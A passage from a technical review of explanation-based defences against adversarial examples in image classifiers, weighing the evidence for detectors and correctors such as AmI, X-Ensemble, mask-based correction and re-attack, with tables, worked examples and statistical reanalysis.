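Denoising, in the last row of the table, is a partial exception. It lost half its reported accuracy but still raised an undefended classifier's accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, although training on adversarial examples achieves more with no extra computation at run time. Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. The accuracy of ATAC and DBD collapsed, while Pei and colleagues' diffusion method kept most of its ImageNet accuracy against an attacker who knew the defence. But its designers measured this themselves, and outsiders have often found stronger attacks.

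### The dispute over AmI

In 2018, Tao and colleagues published AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a detector for face recognition. It finds the neurons that respond to recognisable features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them, weakens the others, and flags a photograph if the altered network gives a different answer from the original. They reported a detection rate of about 90% or more for most attacks.

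Carlini (2019) concluded in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. Carlini made adversarial examples for the original network alone, checked whether each one passed AmI, and tried again if it didn't. This always worked, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected 0% of the resulting examples, although it flagged 9.9% of clean images.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, object that Carlini counted only the cases that AmI missed. They are right that the 0% figure doesn't describe AmI's performance on an arbitrary batch of attacks. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts would imply that AmI caught about 97% of them. But an attacker who can test images in private submits only the one that passes, so a high average detection rate gives little protection.

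They also found that AmI depends heavily on a setting called $\beta$, which controls how much it strengthens the chosen neurons. With $\beta$ at 5 instead of the default 60, AmI caught all the examples it had previously missed. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, give the full counts for 6,705 attack images:

| | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|
| Images that fooled the network, flagged | 1,320 of 1,320 |
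| Images the network still labelled correctly, flagged | 4,948 of 5,385 |

The setting that defeats Carlini's attack also flags 92% of the attacked images that the network still classified correctly. The rate on untouched photographs could be lower, but a detector that flags nearly everything hasn't learned to recognise attacks. Ma and Ye could reproduce AmI's published detection rates only by choosing a different $\beta$ for different attacks, but a defender doesn't know which attack is coming. With the default $\beta$, AmI detected 19% of one kind of patch attack, compared with the published 97%.

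### Attacks on the map itself

A corrector that uses an attribution map gives the attacker one more thing to manipulate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, searched for perturbations that produce both a chosen false label and a map like the clean image's. They tested this on ImageNet with four kinds of map: the plain gradient, class activation maps, Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, and a network trained to predict masks directly. The attacks produced the chosen label 96% to 100% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD.

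The maps were also close to the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap as the area that two highlighted regions share, divided by the area they cover together. For the mask search, the overlap with the clean image's map was 0.21 after PGD and 0.65 after their attack. For the trained network, the figures were 0.29 and 0.93. They suggest this is possible because a map explains only part of what the classifier does, so an attack can change the label and the map separately.

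Zhang and colleagues didn't test a corrector, but an attack like theirs would undermine Kao and colleagues' Grad-CAM method, which works when the region behind the false label lies away from the object. After such an attack, the map for the false label would highlight the object itself, and blurring that region would destroy the evidence for the right label.

The best defence Zhang and colleagues found evidence for is to use several types of map, because a perturbation that fools one type often fails on another. X-Ensemble uses four, but all four work by passing signals backwards through the network. Zhang and colleagues treat such methods as closely related, and consider that the same attack can be extended to cover them.

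Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, show more cleanly that a map can miss the cause of a false label. They changed only a square patch covering about 8% of the picture, so the cause had to be inside it. With an ordinary adversarial patch, 76% of Grad-CAM's total score fell inside the square. With a patch they had optimised to hide from Grad-CAM, the share was 7%, slightly less than if the score were spread evenly over the image. Hiding the patch lowered the attack's success rate from 99.98% to 77.88% when the attacker wanted a particular label, but did not lower it when any wrong label would do.

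An attacker may not even need to see inside the model. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) substantially changed explanation maps in one step, using only the model's predictions and the maps themselves. They faintly blended in the most influential pixels from a picture of the runner-up class. This left the predicted label the same but changed the maps much more than random noise of similar strength did. The attack is a smaller threat to a corrector, which acts only on images with false labels and whose maps need not be published. However, it could cause false alarms in a detector that uses maps, and so send correctly labelled images to be "repaired".

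### How well X-Ensemble's test holds up

X-Ensemble is the best evidence for explanation-based correction, because Wang and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence. Their attack tried to make the classifier give a chosen false label while the detectors called the image clean. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 90%. They conclude that it is very hard to find one perturbation that fools the classifier and the detectors at once.

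The attack left out the detector based on layer-wise relevance propagation, because that detector isn't differentiable in the way the attack requires. But the ImageNet version of X-Ensemble never had that detector, so the attack covered every detector in that version, and accuracy was still 72% to 83%.

Comparing these results with those for attackers who didn't know about the defence reveals a more serious problem. The table gives percentage accuracy against targeted attacks, first for the unaware attacker and then for the informed one.

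| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (20 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89 → 87 | 62 → 67 | 73 → 72 |
| CW | 86 → 90 | 74 → 69 | 79 → 83 |
| DDN | 90 → 90 | 71 → 71 | 79 → 78 |

On average, knowing the defence didn't help the attacker, and in three of the nine cases the informed attacker did worse. That shouldn't happen, because an informed attacker can always fall back on the ordinary attack. Croce and colleagues treat such results as a sign that the adaptive attack is too weak.

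The likely reason for the weakness is a missing gradient. To change a gradient map, an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is zero in networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, and they had to smooth those units before their own attack on the plain gradient would work. Wang and colleagues mention no smoothing. When they attacked single detectors, they fooled the ones based on the raw image and on integrated gradients 98% of the time, but those based on the plain gradient and guided backpropagation only 63% to 69% of the time. Integrated gradients multiply by the pixel values, so they still give the attacker a nonzero gradient. Wang and colleagues read the lower figures as robustness, but a missing gradient would also produce them.

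The attack used to test X-Ensemble also tried only to avoid detection, so it had no way to keep a flagged image misclassified after the repair. An attacker who knew of the repair could average over the random noise it adds. The test used only targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, although causing any wrong label is usually easier. X-Ensemble may be more robust than Pixel Deflection was, but this test can't show that it is.

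### What an adequate test would include

Neither Kao and colleagues nor Morimoto and colleagues report an adaptive attack on their correctors. Morimoto and colleagues followed published guidelines in choosing a varied set of attacks, but every attack in the set aims at the classifier alone. Even without an adaptive attack, re-attack failed on most of the FGSM examples that targeted a low-ranked label.

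Croce and colleagues' recommendations, fitted to a detector followed by a corrector, suggest a test along these lines:

1. The attacker knows the whole pipeline and wins if the final label is wrong, whether the detector missed the image or the corrector failed to repair it.
2. The attack targets what the corrector relies on. For re-attack, that is the short distance back to the original label. For the Grad-CAM corrector, it is the separation between the two labels' regions, and for the mask corrector, the assumption that the false label gives way first as the image blurs.
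3. The attacker averages over random choices and tries several approximations for steps without a useful gradient, such as JPEG compression or the mask search.
4. Attacks that read only the final label, and examples made on other models, serve as a check on the gradient-based results.
5. The tester reports accuracy for the bare classifier under an equally strong attack, and for a range of perturbation sizes. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker may change the image beyond recognition, the attack isn't working.

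Such a test would be practical for re-attack, which usually needs little computation. It would be much slower for the mask corrector. If each correction took six seconds, as with the original iGOS, an attack with 100 steps and 20 random runs per step would take over three hours per image. Croce and colleagues had a similar problem with the counter-attack defence, which takes 20 steps, so they designed their perturbations against a 5-step version and then tested them on the full one.

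## What restores the label: finding the altered pixels or lowering the wrong score

A corrector can restore the original label by undoing the attacker's changes, or by making some other change that lowers the false label's score far enough. Wang et al. and Kao et al. designed their correctors to undo the attack, whereas re-attack is designed only to lower the score.

Let $l$ be the false label, $y$ the original one, and $g^{(l)}$ and $g^{(y)}$ the gradients of their scores. A small edit $\Delta$ to the attacked image changes the false label's lead over the original by roughly

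$$\sum_i \big(g_i^{(l)} - g_i^{(y)}\big)\,\Delta_i .$$

The original label returns when the lead disappears, as long as no third label is ahead. Choosing $\Delta = -\delta$ undoes the attack, but many other edits also make the sum negative enough. In one of Morimoto and colleagues' ImageNet examples, LocalSearch had substantially changed the back of a vehicle, and a re-attack restored the right label with those changes still in the picture.

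If explanation maps locate the altered pixels, editing the region they mark should work better than editing the same number of pixels at random. But that result wouldn't prove that the maps find altered pixels, because they can also mark places where any change has a large effect on the classifier's score. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) reports that PGD needs a much smaller perturbation when the attacker confines it to the region the map marks. That attack starts from a clean image, which has no altered pixels, so the map shows where the score is easy to change. A corrector can use that information just as an attacker can.

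### What the mask search does in one step

Kao and colleagues' mask corrector blends the attacked image $x'$ with a blurred copy $b$ and looks for the mask $m$ that makes the false label least probable. They don't analyse what this does to individual pixels, but the chain rule is enough to work it out. Let $g$ be the gradient of the false label's score and let $d = x' - b$, the fine detail that blurring removes. Changing $m_i$ slightly moves pixel $i$ by $d_i$ times as much, so

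$$\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial m_i} = g_i d_i .$$

The search starts with every $m_i$ at 1. A step of size $\eta$ changes $m_i$ to $1 - \eta g_i d_i$, and clipping returns any value above 1 to 1. The pixel itself changes by $(m_i - 1)\,d_i$, which gives

$$\Delta x_i = \begin{cases} -\eta\, g_i d_i^2 & \text{if } g_i d_i > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

up to the point where the pixel reaches its blurred value. This holds for grey images, and for colour images if each channel has its own mask.

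A re-attack that follows the gradient would change the pixel by $-\eta g_i$. The mask step is therefore a re-attack weighted towards fine detail. It leaves a pixel unchanged if blurring it would raise the false label's score. The attacker's changes affect the step only through the gradient and their share of $d$.

That share is often small. Blurring is linear, so $d$ is the original picture's fine detail plus the perturbation's. If the attack moves no pixel by more than 0.03, it contributes at most 0.06 to $d$. A sharp edge in a photograph can easily differ from its blurred copy by 0.3, which after squaring gives it 25 times the largest weight the perturbation could produce alone. In a patch of clear sky, nearly all the fine detail comes from the attack, so blurring there repairs the image, but the search reaches such patches slowly and Kao and colleagues stop it early.

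iGOS, the search they adapted, averages the gradient over $S$ blends of the attacked image and its blurred copy. Because $d_i$ is the same for every blend, the formula keeps its form and only $g_i$ changes. At the first step it becomes

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{s}{S}\,\frac{\partial F_l(x_s)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad x_s = \tfrac{s}{S}x' + \big(1-\tfrac{s}{S}\big)b .$$

The formula holds for the three-pixel classifier. Its gradient is $(4, -2, 2)$, and the attacked stop sign differs from its blurred copy by $d = (-0.1, -0.1, 0.25)$. The products $g_i d_i$ are −0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so pixel 1 doesn't change. With $\eta = 0.5$, the other two change by $+0.01$ and $-0.0625$. The result is $(0.2,\ 0.41,\ 0.8375)$ with a score of 0.055, which matches one step of the search worked by hand earlier. Averaging over 20 blends multiplies a linear model's gradient by 0.525, so iGOS would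 need a step size of about 0.95 to reach the same image.

This table shows how much each pixel contributed to the attack's rise in score and to the fall under each kind of correction:

| Pixel | Rise under the attack | Fall under a gradient re-attack | Fall under the mask step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 17% | 86% |

The score has to fall by 0.2 to restore "stop", and with only two labels it doesn't matter which pixels lower it. Most of the drop from masking comes from a pixel that accounted for a quarter of the attack.

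Over many steps, the search can move each pixel anywhere between its attacked and blurred values. Minimising over masks is therefore the same as minimising $F_l$ over all images within those limits. This amounts to an attack on the false label, with a separate limit on how far each pixel can change.

Qi and colleagues, who designed iGOS, note that optimising a mask is similar to an adversarial attack except for the smoothness penalty, and they worried that a mask might fool the network without explaining anything. To guard against this, they also added random noise to the image at each point along the path and allowed coarser masks. On a coarse 28-by-28 mask, dropping the smoothness penalty lowered the insertion score only from 0.570 to 0.518, a much smaller fall than at full resolution. Dropping the noise at full resolution lowered the insertion score from 0.525 to 0.419. In one picture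 of a daddy longlegs, the mask made with noise revealed the legs in full, but the one made without it may have lowered the network's score merely by breaking each leg.

Kao and colleagues use a full-resolution mask without the penalty, the setting in which Qi and colleagues found the most adversarial masks. Kao and colleagues don't say whether they kept the noise. The mask could still cover some of the altered pixels, because the attacker also followed a gradient, but the objective doesn't specifically reward this.

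### How well maps match the damage

An experimenter, unlike a defender, has the original image and can see which pixels were altered. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divided ImageNet pictures into 13-by-13-pixel squares and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. They measured how much the original label's score rose and the false label's score fell. Across 5,000 adversarial examples, restoring the most heavily altered squares tended to change the scores most, but the link was weaker for iterative FGSM, which changes every pixel.

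They then measured how much of the perturbation lay in the highest-scoring 30% of a class activation map:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|B \odot \delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2},$$

where $B$ is 1 inside that area and 0 outside. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would score $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, so a value slightly above one half is no sign of a match. An attack designed to make sparse, structured changes had the highest overlap and iterative FGSM the lowest, and the choice among three kinds of map made little difference.

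Xu and colleagues also found that an attack lowers the original label's score in some parts of an image and raises the false label's score in others. In a picture of a Japanese spaniel misclassified as a "bullfrog", the changes on the dog's face mainly lowered the score for "spaniel", while changes elsewhere raised the score for "bullfrog". A corrector that uses only the false label's map would tend to find the changes that raise the false label's score and miss those that lower the original's. Removing the changes it finds may be enough to restore the label, but the ones it misses would remain in the image.

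Comparing the two labels' maps should help restore the correct label. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, normalised the guided-backpropagation maps for two classes and subtracted one from the other, keeping only the positive differences. They then perturbed the top-ranked pixels of CW examples on ImageNet. This recovered more accuracy than ranking pixels by the ordinary maps, most of which looked the same before and after the attack. Perturbing too many pixels lowered accuracy again because it destroyed the real object.

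This is good evidence that the choice of pixels matters. It doesn't show that the better map found more of the attacker's changes, because the difference between two labels' maps also ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the gap between the two labels' scores. Gu and Tresp explain the result in terms of that gap, and they don't present the method as an effective defence.

### Guided edits compared with unguided ones

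Kao and colleagues' tests come closest to a direct comparison, because they include the same operations with and without a map. These are the correction rates averaged over their seven attacks, with Integrated Grad-CAM as the map:

| Dataset | Delete at random | Delete in the marked region | Blur everywhere | Blur in the marked region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.9% | 31.1% | 48.0% | 35.8% |
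| CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 24.8% | 27.1% | 32.2% |
| ImageNet, 15 classes | 29.7% | 32.3% | 20.9% | 57.9% |

With deletion, the map adds one to five points. On MNIST, deletion guided by the map did worse than random deletion against the $L_2$ versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD, and better against the other four attacks. MNIST should suit deletion well, since turning a background pixel black restores it exactly.

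With blurring, using the map gains 37 points on ImageNet and loses 12 on MNIST. The ImageNet gain is large, but it could come from blurring less of the picture rather than from blurring the right part. The deletion test has a similar flaw, because Kao and colleagues don't report how many pixels each version removed. Deletion also leaves black borders, and when they made the same edits to clean images, blurring hurt the classifier less than deletion did.

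Total variance minimisation (TVM), one of two methods compared with X-Ensemble that use no attribution map, drops a random half of the pixels and rebuilds a smooth picture from the rest. On ImageNet, X-Ensemble beat TVM by only one to five points on six of the eight attacks, but by nine points on untargeted PGD and 24 on FGSM. TVM's accuracy was 75% on both clean images and untargeted DDN examples, so the smoothing removed essentially all of that attack's effect without locating the altered pixels. On CIFAR-10, TVM's accuracy was only 29% to 34% under attack, but it was just 35% on clean images, so the smoothing lowered accuracy far more than the attacks did.

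PixelDefend, the other method compared with X-Ensemble, uses a generative model to make an image more like ordinary pictures. It did better in five of the sixteen tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, by up to five points.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the map, because X-Ensemble also had its fine-tuned classifier and a detector that keeps most clean images from being repaired. TVM apparently had neither, so X-Ensemble's lead could come from the fine-tuning, the detector or the map.

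Pixel Deflection is the clearest case of a repair that can't have removed much of the attack. Prakash and colleagues replaced 100 pixels in their main test, but also tried other numbers. Against FGSM, the wavelet filter alone gave 41% accuracy on ImageNet. In a separate test of the defence, accuracy was 76% with ten replacements, 80% with 100 and 69% with 10,000. FGSM changes nearly every pixel in a photograph, so replacing ten leaves almost all of the attack in place. The replacements probably worked because the wrong label was easy to disturb, and adding more of them eventually damaged the picture.

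Pei and colleagues' diffusion method provides better evidence for the map, since it clearly beat every uniform noise level they compared. But to show that the map chose the right places, and that mixing two noise levels wasn't enough by itself, they would need to test marked areas of the same size in the wrong places.

### Masking the highest-scoring pixels

Jha and colleagues based their detector on the expectation that adversarial examples depend on a few high-scoring pixels. On MNIST, blacking out the 10% of pixels with the highest integrated gradients changed 6% of clean labels. Blacking out the top 20% changed 19% of clean labels and 53% to 72% of adversarial ones.

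On ImageNet, much smaller masks were enough. Blacking out the top 0.1% of pixels changed the label of 18% of clean images, and the top 0.4% changed 33%. This table shows the full results for the larger masks:

| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| CW | 53% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |

The range for FGSM covers three perturbation sizes, 2, 5 and 10, and the rate barely depended on which they used.

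Jha and colleagues also tested patches on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A banana patch covering 25% of the picture fooled the classifier 347 times, a toaster patch of the same size 376 times, and a baseball patch of 50 by 50 pixels 747 times. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label in 99.7%, 98.1% and 99.2% of these cases, respectively. Most of the masked pixels lay on the patch, so here the map did point to the alteration.

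For the other attacks, the clean images are the most informative part of the experiment. Masking their top-scoring pixels changed a third of the ImageNet labels, even though no attacker had altered these images. Integrated gradients highlight pixels that the label depends on, whether or not an attacker changed them. Adversarial labels changed two to three times as often, but Jha and colleagues didn't test masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels, so part of the difference may arise because any disturbance can easily change an adversarial example's label.

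The 71% for PGD on ImageNet is an upper limit on how many original labels the masking restored, because any new label counted as a change.

These results are compatible with Qi and colleagues' finding that the false label depends on almost the whole attacked image. A label that depends on nearly all of many small changes is easy to remove by changing a few pixels, even when the attack is not concentrated in any one region.

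### The missing experiment

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would make equally large edits to the same adversarial examples and choose the pixels in three ways:

1. The pixels with the highest scores in the false label's map.
2. Random pixels. For a map that marks a connected region, such as Grad-CAM, this should be a region of the same shape in a random place.
3. The pixels through which the true perturbation did most to raise the false label's lead. Ranking them by the size of the change alone wouldn't work for FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel equally.

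Each choice of pixels needs two kinds of edit. One replaces the pixels with blurred values, as a real corrector might. The other restores their original values, which removes the perturbation without side effects but is something only an experimenter can do.

The attacked stop sign shows why a test needs both restoring original values and blurring. Pixel 1 carried half of the attack, and putting back its original value lowers the score from 0.2 to −0.2, which restores "stop". Blurring the same pixel raises the score to 0.6, while blurring pixel 3, which carried only a quarter of the attack, lowers it to −0.3. If we tested only with blurring, we would wrongly conclude that knowing which pixels were altered is useless.

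If restoring original pixel values works better in the regions the map selects than in random ones, the map has found alterations that affect the label. If the map beats random choice only when the regions are blurred, its advantage comes from lowering the false label's score. The experimenter should also record both labels' scores and compare guided and random edits that lower the false label's score by the same amount. If guided edits still restore the original label more often, the map must help in some other way, such as by steering edits away from the real object.

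The mask corrector needs a slightly different test, in which its mask values are shuffled among the pixels. This would keep the amount of blending the same but randomize where it occurs. A re-attack with the same $L_2$ size would then show whether restricting the changes to blurring helps.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran part of this experiment in *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*. They removed random parts of the true perturbation from CIFAR-10 examples and measured the classifier's accuracy. For most attacks, accuracy improved significantly only after they removed at least 60% of the perturbation, though CW examples recovered sooner. In a two-label linear model, the share to remove is the false label's lead divided by the amount the attack raised that lead. For the stop sign, that is 0.2 out of 0.8, or 25%.

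Putting back a random 5% of the original pixels should correct very few examples from most attacks, which leaves plenty of room for a map to do better. In Wang and colleagues' toy experiment, setting the top 5% of pixels to zero restored about a third of the labels. If putting back those pixels' original values worked as well, and putting back a random 5% did not, that would be strong evidence that the map had found the changes that caused the wrong labels.

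Such a test would need far more images than the few dozen per attack that Kao and colleagues seem to have used on ImageNet. Distinguishing a 30% correction rate from a 35% one by the usual statistical standards would require about 1,400 images per method, or fewer if every method is tested on the same images. The classifier would also have to stay the same throughout, with no fine-tuning on repaired images.

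## Why success depends on the attack

On CIFAR-10, Kao and colleagues' mask corrector restored 87% of CW examples but only 47% of examples from the $L_2$ version of FGSM. Both tests used the same corrector and classifier, so the difference must come from the attacks. A linear model with two labels explains much of this difference.

### The shift and the margin

Let $m$ be the original label's lead over the false label on the clean image, and let $S$ be the amount by which the attack shifts that lead. After the attack, the false label is ahead by $S - m$. Suppose a correction undoes a share $r$ of the shift but also destroys genuine evidence for the original label worth $c$. The original label returns only if

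$$rS - c > S - m.$$

With a margin of 1, these are the shares that a corrector has to undo:

| Attack's shift $S$ | No damage ($c = 0$) | Some damage ($c = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 77% |

The corrector can reverse an attack that stops just past the decision boundary by undoing a twentieth of the perturbation, but it must undo two-thirds if the attack goes three times as far as necessary. If $c$ is larger than $m$, the correction fails even when it removes the whole perturbation.

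CW examples have $S$ almost equal to $m$, so the condition becomes $rS > c$, meaning the corrector only has to repair more than it damages. Blurring the whole image restored 28% of CW examples on CIFAR-10 and between 22% and 32% of examples from each of the other six attacks. These similar rates suggest that the damage from blurring limits the method, whatever the attack.

Re-attack fits the same model, except that its push only has to exceed $S - m$. This threshold is 0.05 in the first row of the table and 2 in the last, forty times as much.

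Real networks aren't linear, but Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's raw score rises almost linearly along the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version. The correlation was above 0.9 on 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the condition is a rough guide, because a corrector usually moves the image off that line and a third label can end up with the highest score.

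### How far past the boundary the attacks go

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) estimated the smallest change that would alter each image's label, for 100 clean images and their adversarial versions. If the score changes at the same rate on both sides of the boundary, the averages for the two groups give a rough estimate of the share of the attack's effect that a harmless corrector would have to undo.

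| Images | CIFAR-10, distance | CIFAR-10, share to undo | MNIST, distance | MNIST, share to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.385 | – | 3.557 | – |
| FGSM | 0.274 | 42% | 0.109 | 3% |
| BIM | 0.033 | 8% | 0.026 | 0.7% |
| JSMA | 0.013 | 3% | 0.055 | 1.5% |
| CW | 0.0005 | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.01% |

The order of the attacks on CIFAR-10 matches the mask corrector's results, where FGSM was hardest to correct, then BIM, then CW. The MNIST column also fits, since every attack there ended close to the boundary compared with the clean margin, and the mask corrector's rates varied much less, from 85% to 97%. Kao and colleagues didn't report the size of their attacks and used other classifiers, so the distances may not apply exactly to their experiments. The FGSM estimate for CIFAR-10 is also imprecise, with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.44.

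The software matters as much as the name of the attack. Zhao and colleagues ran FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a fixed change of 0.05 per colour value. Foolbox, the library behind the high re-attack rates, instead tunes each attack to find the smallest perturbation that works (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017, *Foolbox*). According to Foolbox's documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, FGSM tries 1,000 sizes between 0 and 1 and keeps the first that changes the label. The average FGSM example in the re-attack tests on CIFAR-10 changed each colour value by about 0.02, so a last step of 0.001 overshoots by at most about 5%. The first row of the table of shifts covers this easy case.

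Perturbations vary in how easily they can be undone, as well as in distance. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial ImageNet pictures, photographed the prints and counted how many got their correct label back. They gave their perturbation budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61% | 13% |
| BIM | 72% | 40% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely label | 82% | 72% |

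A larger budget made every attack harder to undo, as the linear model predicts. But the attack aimed at the least likely label was the easiest to undo, although one might expect it to be the hardest. Kurakin and colleagues think iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. In the notation above, these attacks have a higher $r$.

In another version, the classifier had to be at least 80% confident in its answer. For BIM at budget 16, the share of restored labels rose from 40% to 60%, while for FGSM it fell from 13% to 5%. Editing can therefore sometimes correct a mistake even when the classifier is confident in it. Each test used about 100 pictures, and fewer than that counted towards the first set of rates, so the smaller differences may be noise.

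### How much the published rates can bear

Kao and colleagues don't say how many adversarial examples they used, but their percentages indicate the approximate number. For CW on CIFAR-10, the eight rates for JPEG compression, full blur, the four Grad-CAM versions and the two mask versions all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 47. A sample of 94 would also fit, but only if all eight counts were even. The same reasoning gives 43 to 59 images for the other CIFAR-10 attacks, 23 to 29 for ImageNet and roughly 54 to 99 for MNIST. A few entries fit no common sample size.

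These are the mask corrector's CIFAR-10 results without JPEG compression, with the inferred counts. The last column gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

| Attack | Restored | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM $L_2$ | 21 of 45 | 47% | 33–61% |
| FGSM $L_\infty$ | 25 of 43 | 58% | 43–72% |
| BIM $L_2$ | about 36 of 59 | 61% | 48–72% |
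| BIM $L_\infty$ | 42 of 59 | 71% | 59–81% |
| PGD $L_2$ | 41 of 59 | 69% | 57–80% |
| PGD $L_\infty$ | 42 of 54 | 78% | 65–87% |
| CW $L_2$ | 41 of 47 | 87% | 75–94% |

The gap between FGSM $L_2$ and CW is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. With JPEG compression the gap is larger, at 19 of 45 (29% to 57%) for FGSM $L_2$ and 44 of 47 (83% to 98%) for CW. CW's lead over FGSM $L_\infty$ and PGD $L_\infty$'s lead over FGSM $L_2$ are each about three standard errors and probably real, even with 21 possible pairs among the seven attacks.

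Most of the other differences between attacks are too small to distinguish from chance. CW's lead over PGD $L_2$ is about two standard errors, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance when 21 pairs are compared. The data show no clear difference between BIM and PGD, between the two FGSM versions, or between CW and PGD $L_\infty$. The ImageNet samples are even smaller. The mask corrector's 67% success rate against FGSM $L_2$ comes from 16 of 24 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%.

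The denoising autoencoder's results also support the broad pattern. The autoencoder restored 29% of FGSM $L_2$ examples on CIFAR-10 and 73% of CW examples, and its success rates put the attacks in almost the same order as the mask corrector's. These rates don't fit the sample sizes above, so Kao and colleagues apparently tested it on other images, and chance differences between images are unlikely to explain the similar order. The autoencoder had the same difficulty with FGSM without using attribution maps, so poor maps can't be the whole reason that FGSM is hard to correct.

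### The mask corrector against re-attack

Morimoto and colleagues compared their method with the mask corrector on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are the CIFAR-10 rates:

| Method | FGSM $L_\infty$ | BIM $L_2$ | BIM $L_\infty$ | CW $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 45.5% | 44.6% | 61.7% | 73.1% |
| Mask corrector, better version | 58.1% | 61.6% | 72.9% | 93.6% |
| Re-attack with FGSM | 99.0% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

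The last row is a new measurement, and the other two come from Kao and colleagues' own tests, on different images. Sampling error can't explain the gap on FGSM, where the mask corrector's interval ends at 72%. On CW, the difference is three images out of 47.

The size of the attacks is a bigger problem. Morimoto and colleagues say they took their attack settings from Kao and colleagues' paper, but that paper doesn't list any. Re-attack's 99.0% on FGSM is nearly the same as the 99.2% it reached at Foolbox's defaults, so both sets of examples may lie just past the decision boundary. If Kao and colleagues used a fixed perturbation budget, their corrector had to correct harder examples. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that the mask corrector may do worse on FGSM and BIM because of the examples' distance from the boundary and faulty explanations.

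The comparison also leaves out FGSM $L_2$, the attack the mask corrector handled worst on CIFAR-10, and it leaves out ImageNet, where the mask corrector did well after JPEG compression. Re-attack is probably the better corrector for examples near the boundary. The published figures don't show which is better for examples far beyond it.

### Where re-attack starts to fail

Morimoto and colleagues' tests of re-attack combined with a detector provide some evidence on harder examples. They adopted Zhao and colleagues' setup, in which FGSM makes a fixed change of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, more than twice Foolbox's average. Depending on its settings, the detector caught 52% to 84% of the FGSM examples, and the full pipeline labelled 42% to 67% correctly. Dividing the share labelled correctly by the share caught shows that re-attack with FGSM repaired 78% to 79% of the examples it received, compared with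 about 99% for BIM and nearly all for CW. Even 78% may overstate how well re-attack works, because this detector selects images whose label changes easily, which re-attack corrects best.

Targeted attacks cause more trouble. This table shows how re-attack's correction rate changed when the attacker's target moved from the classifier's second-ranked label to its fifth-ranked one:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
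|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99% → 17% | 96% → 12% | 92% → 16% |
| BIM | 99% → 87% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 89% |
| CW | 99% → 95% | 100% → 88% | 97% → 83% |
| JSMA | 99% → 87% | 99% → 77% | 100% → 85% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% → 93% | 100% → 86% | 73% → 52% |

For most attacks, a lower-ranked target label reduces re-attack's success by 5 to 25 points. The collapse on FGSM has more to do with the size of its perturbation. FGSM takes a single straight step, which has to grow until the target label happens to become the top prediction. On CIFAR-10, its average perturbation grew from 1.06 for the second-ranked label to 9.18 for the fifth, while BIM reached the fifth-ranked label with 0.44.

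A perturbation of 9.18 is a change of about 0.17 per colour value, and on MNIST the change is 0.45 per pixel, nearly halfway from black to white. Changes this large are visible, so although the 12% and 17% are good evidence that re-attack has a limit, they are weaker evidence about attacks that a person would miss.

### Two ways for the push to go wrong

Morimoto and colleagues describe two geometries in which re-attack returns a wrong label. In one, a third label's region lies between the false label's region and the original's. Suppose a sign classifier depends on a single quantity $t$ and gives "stop" a score of 0, "yield" a score of $t - 1$ and "speed limit" a score of $2t - 3$. It outputs "stop" when $t$ is below 1, "yield" when $t$ is between 1 and 2, and "speed limit" when $t$ is above 2.

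An attack moves a stop sign from $t = 0$ to $t = 2.1$. Re-attack moves it back in exactly the right direction, but the search ends just below $t = 2$, where the label changes to "yield". Restoring "stop" would require undoing more than 52% of the attack. The two-label condition requires only 29%, because it ignores "yield". Continuing past the first new label wouldn't solve the problem, since the defender doesn't know how many labels to pass.

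In the other geometry, the original label's region is next door but the push leads elsewhere. The cross-entropy gradient given earlier, rearranged for the false label $l$ at the attacked image, shows how this can happen:

$$\nabla L = \sum_{k \neq l} p_k\,\big(g^{(k)} - g^{(l)}\big).$$

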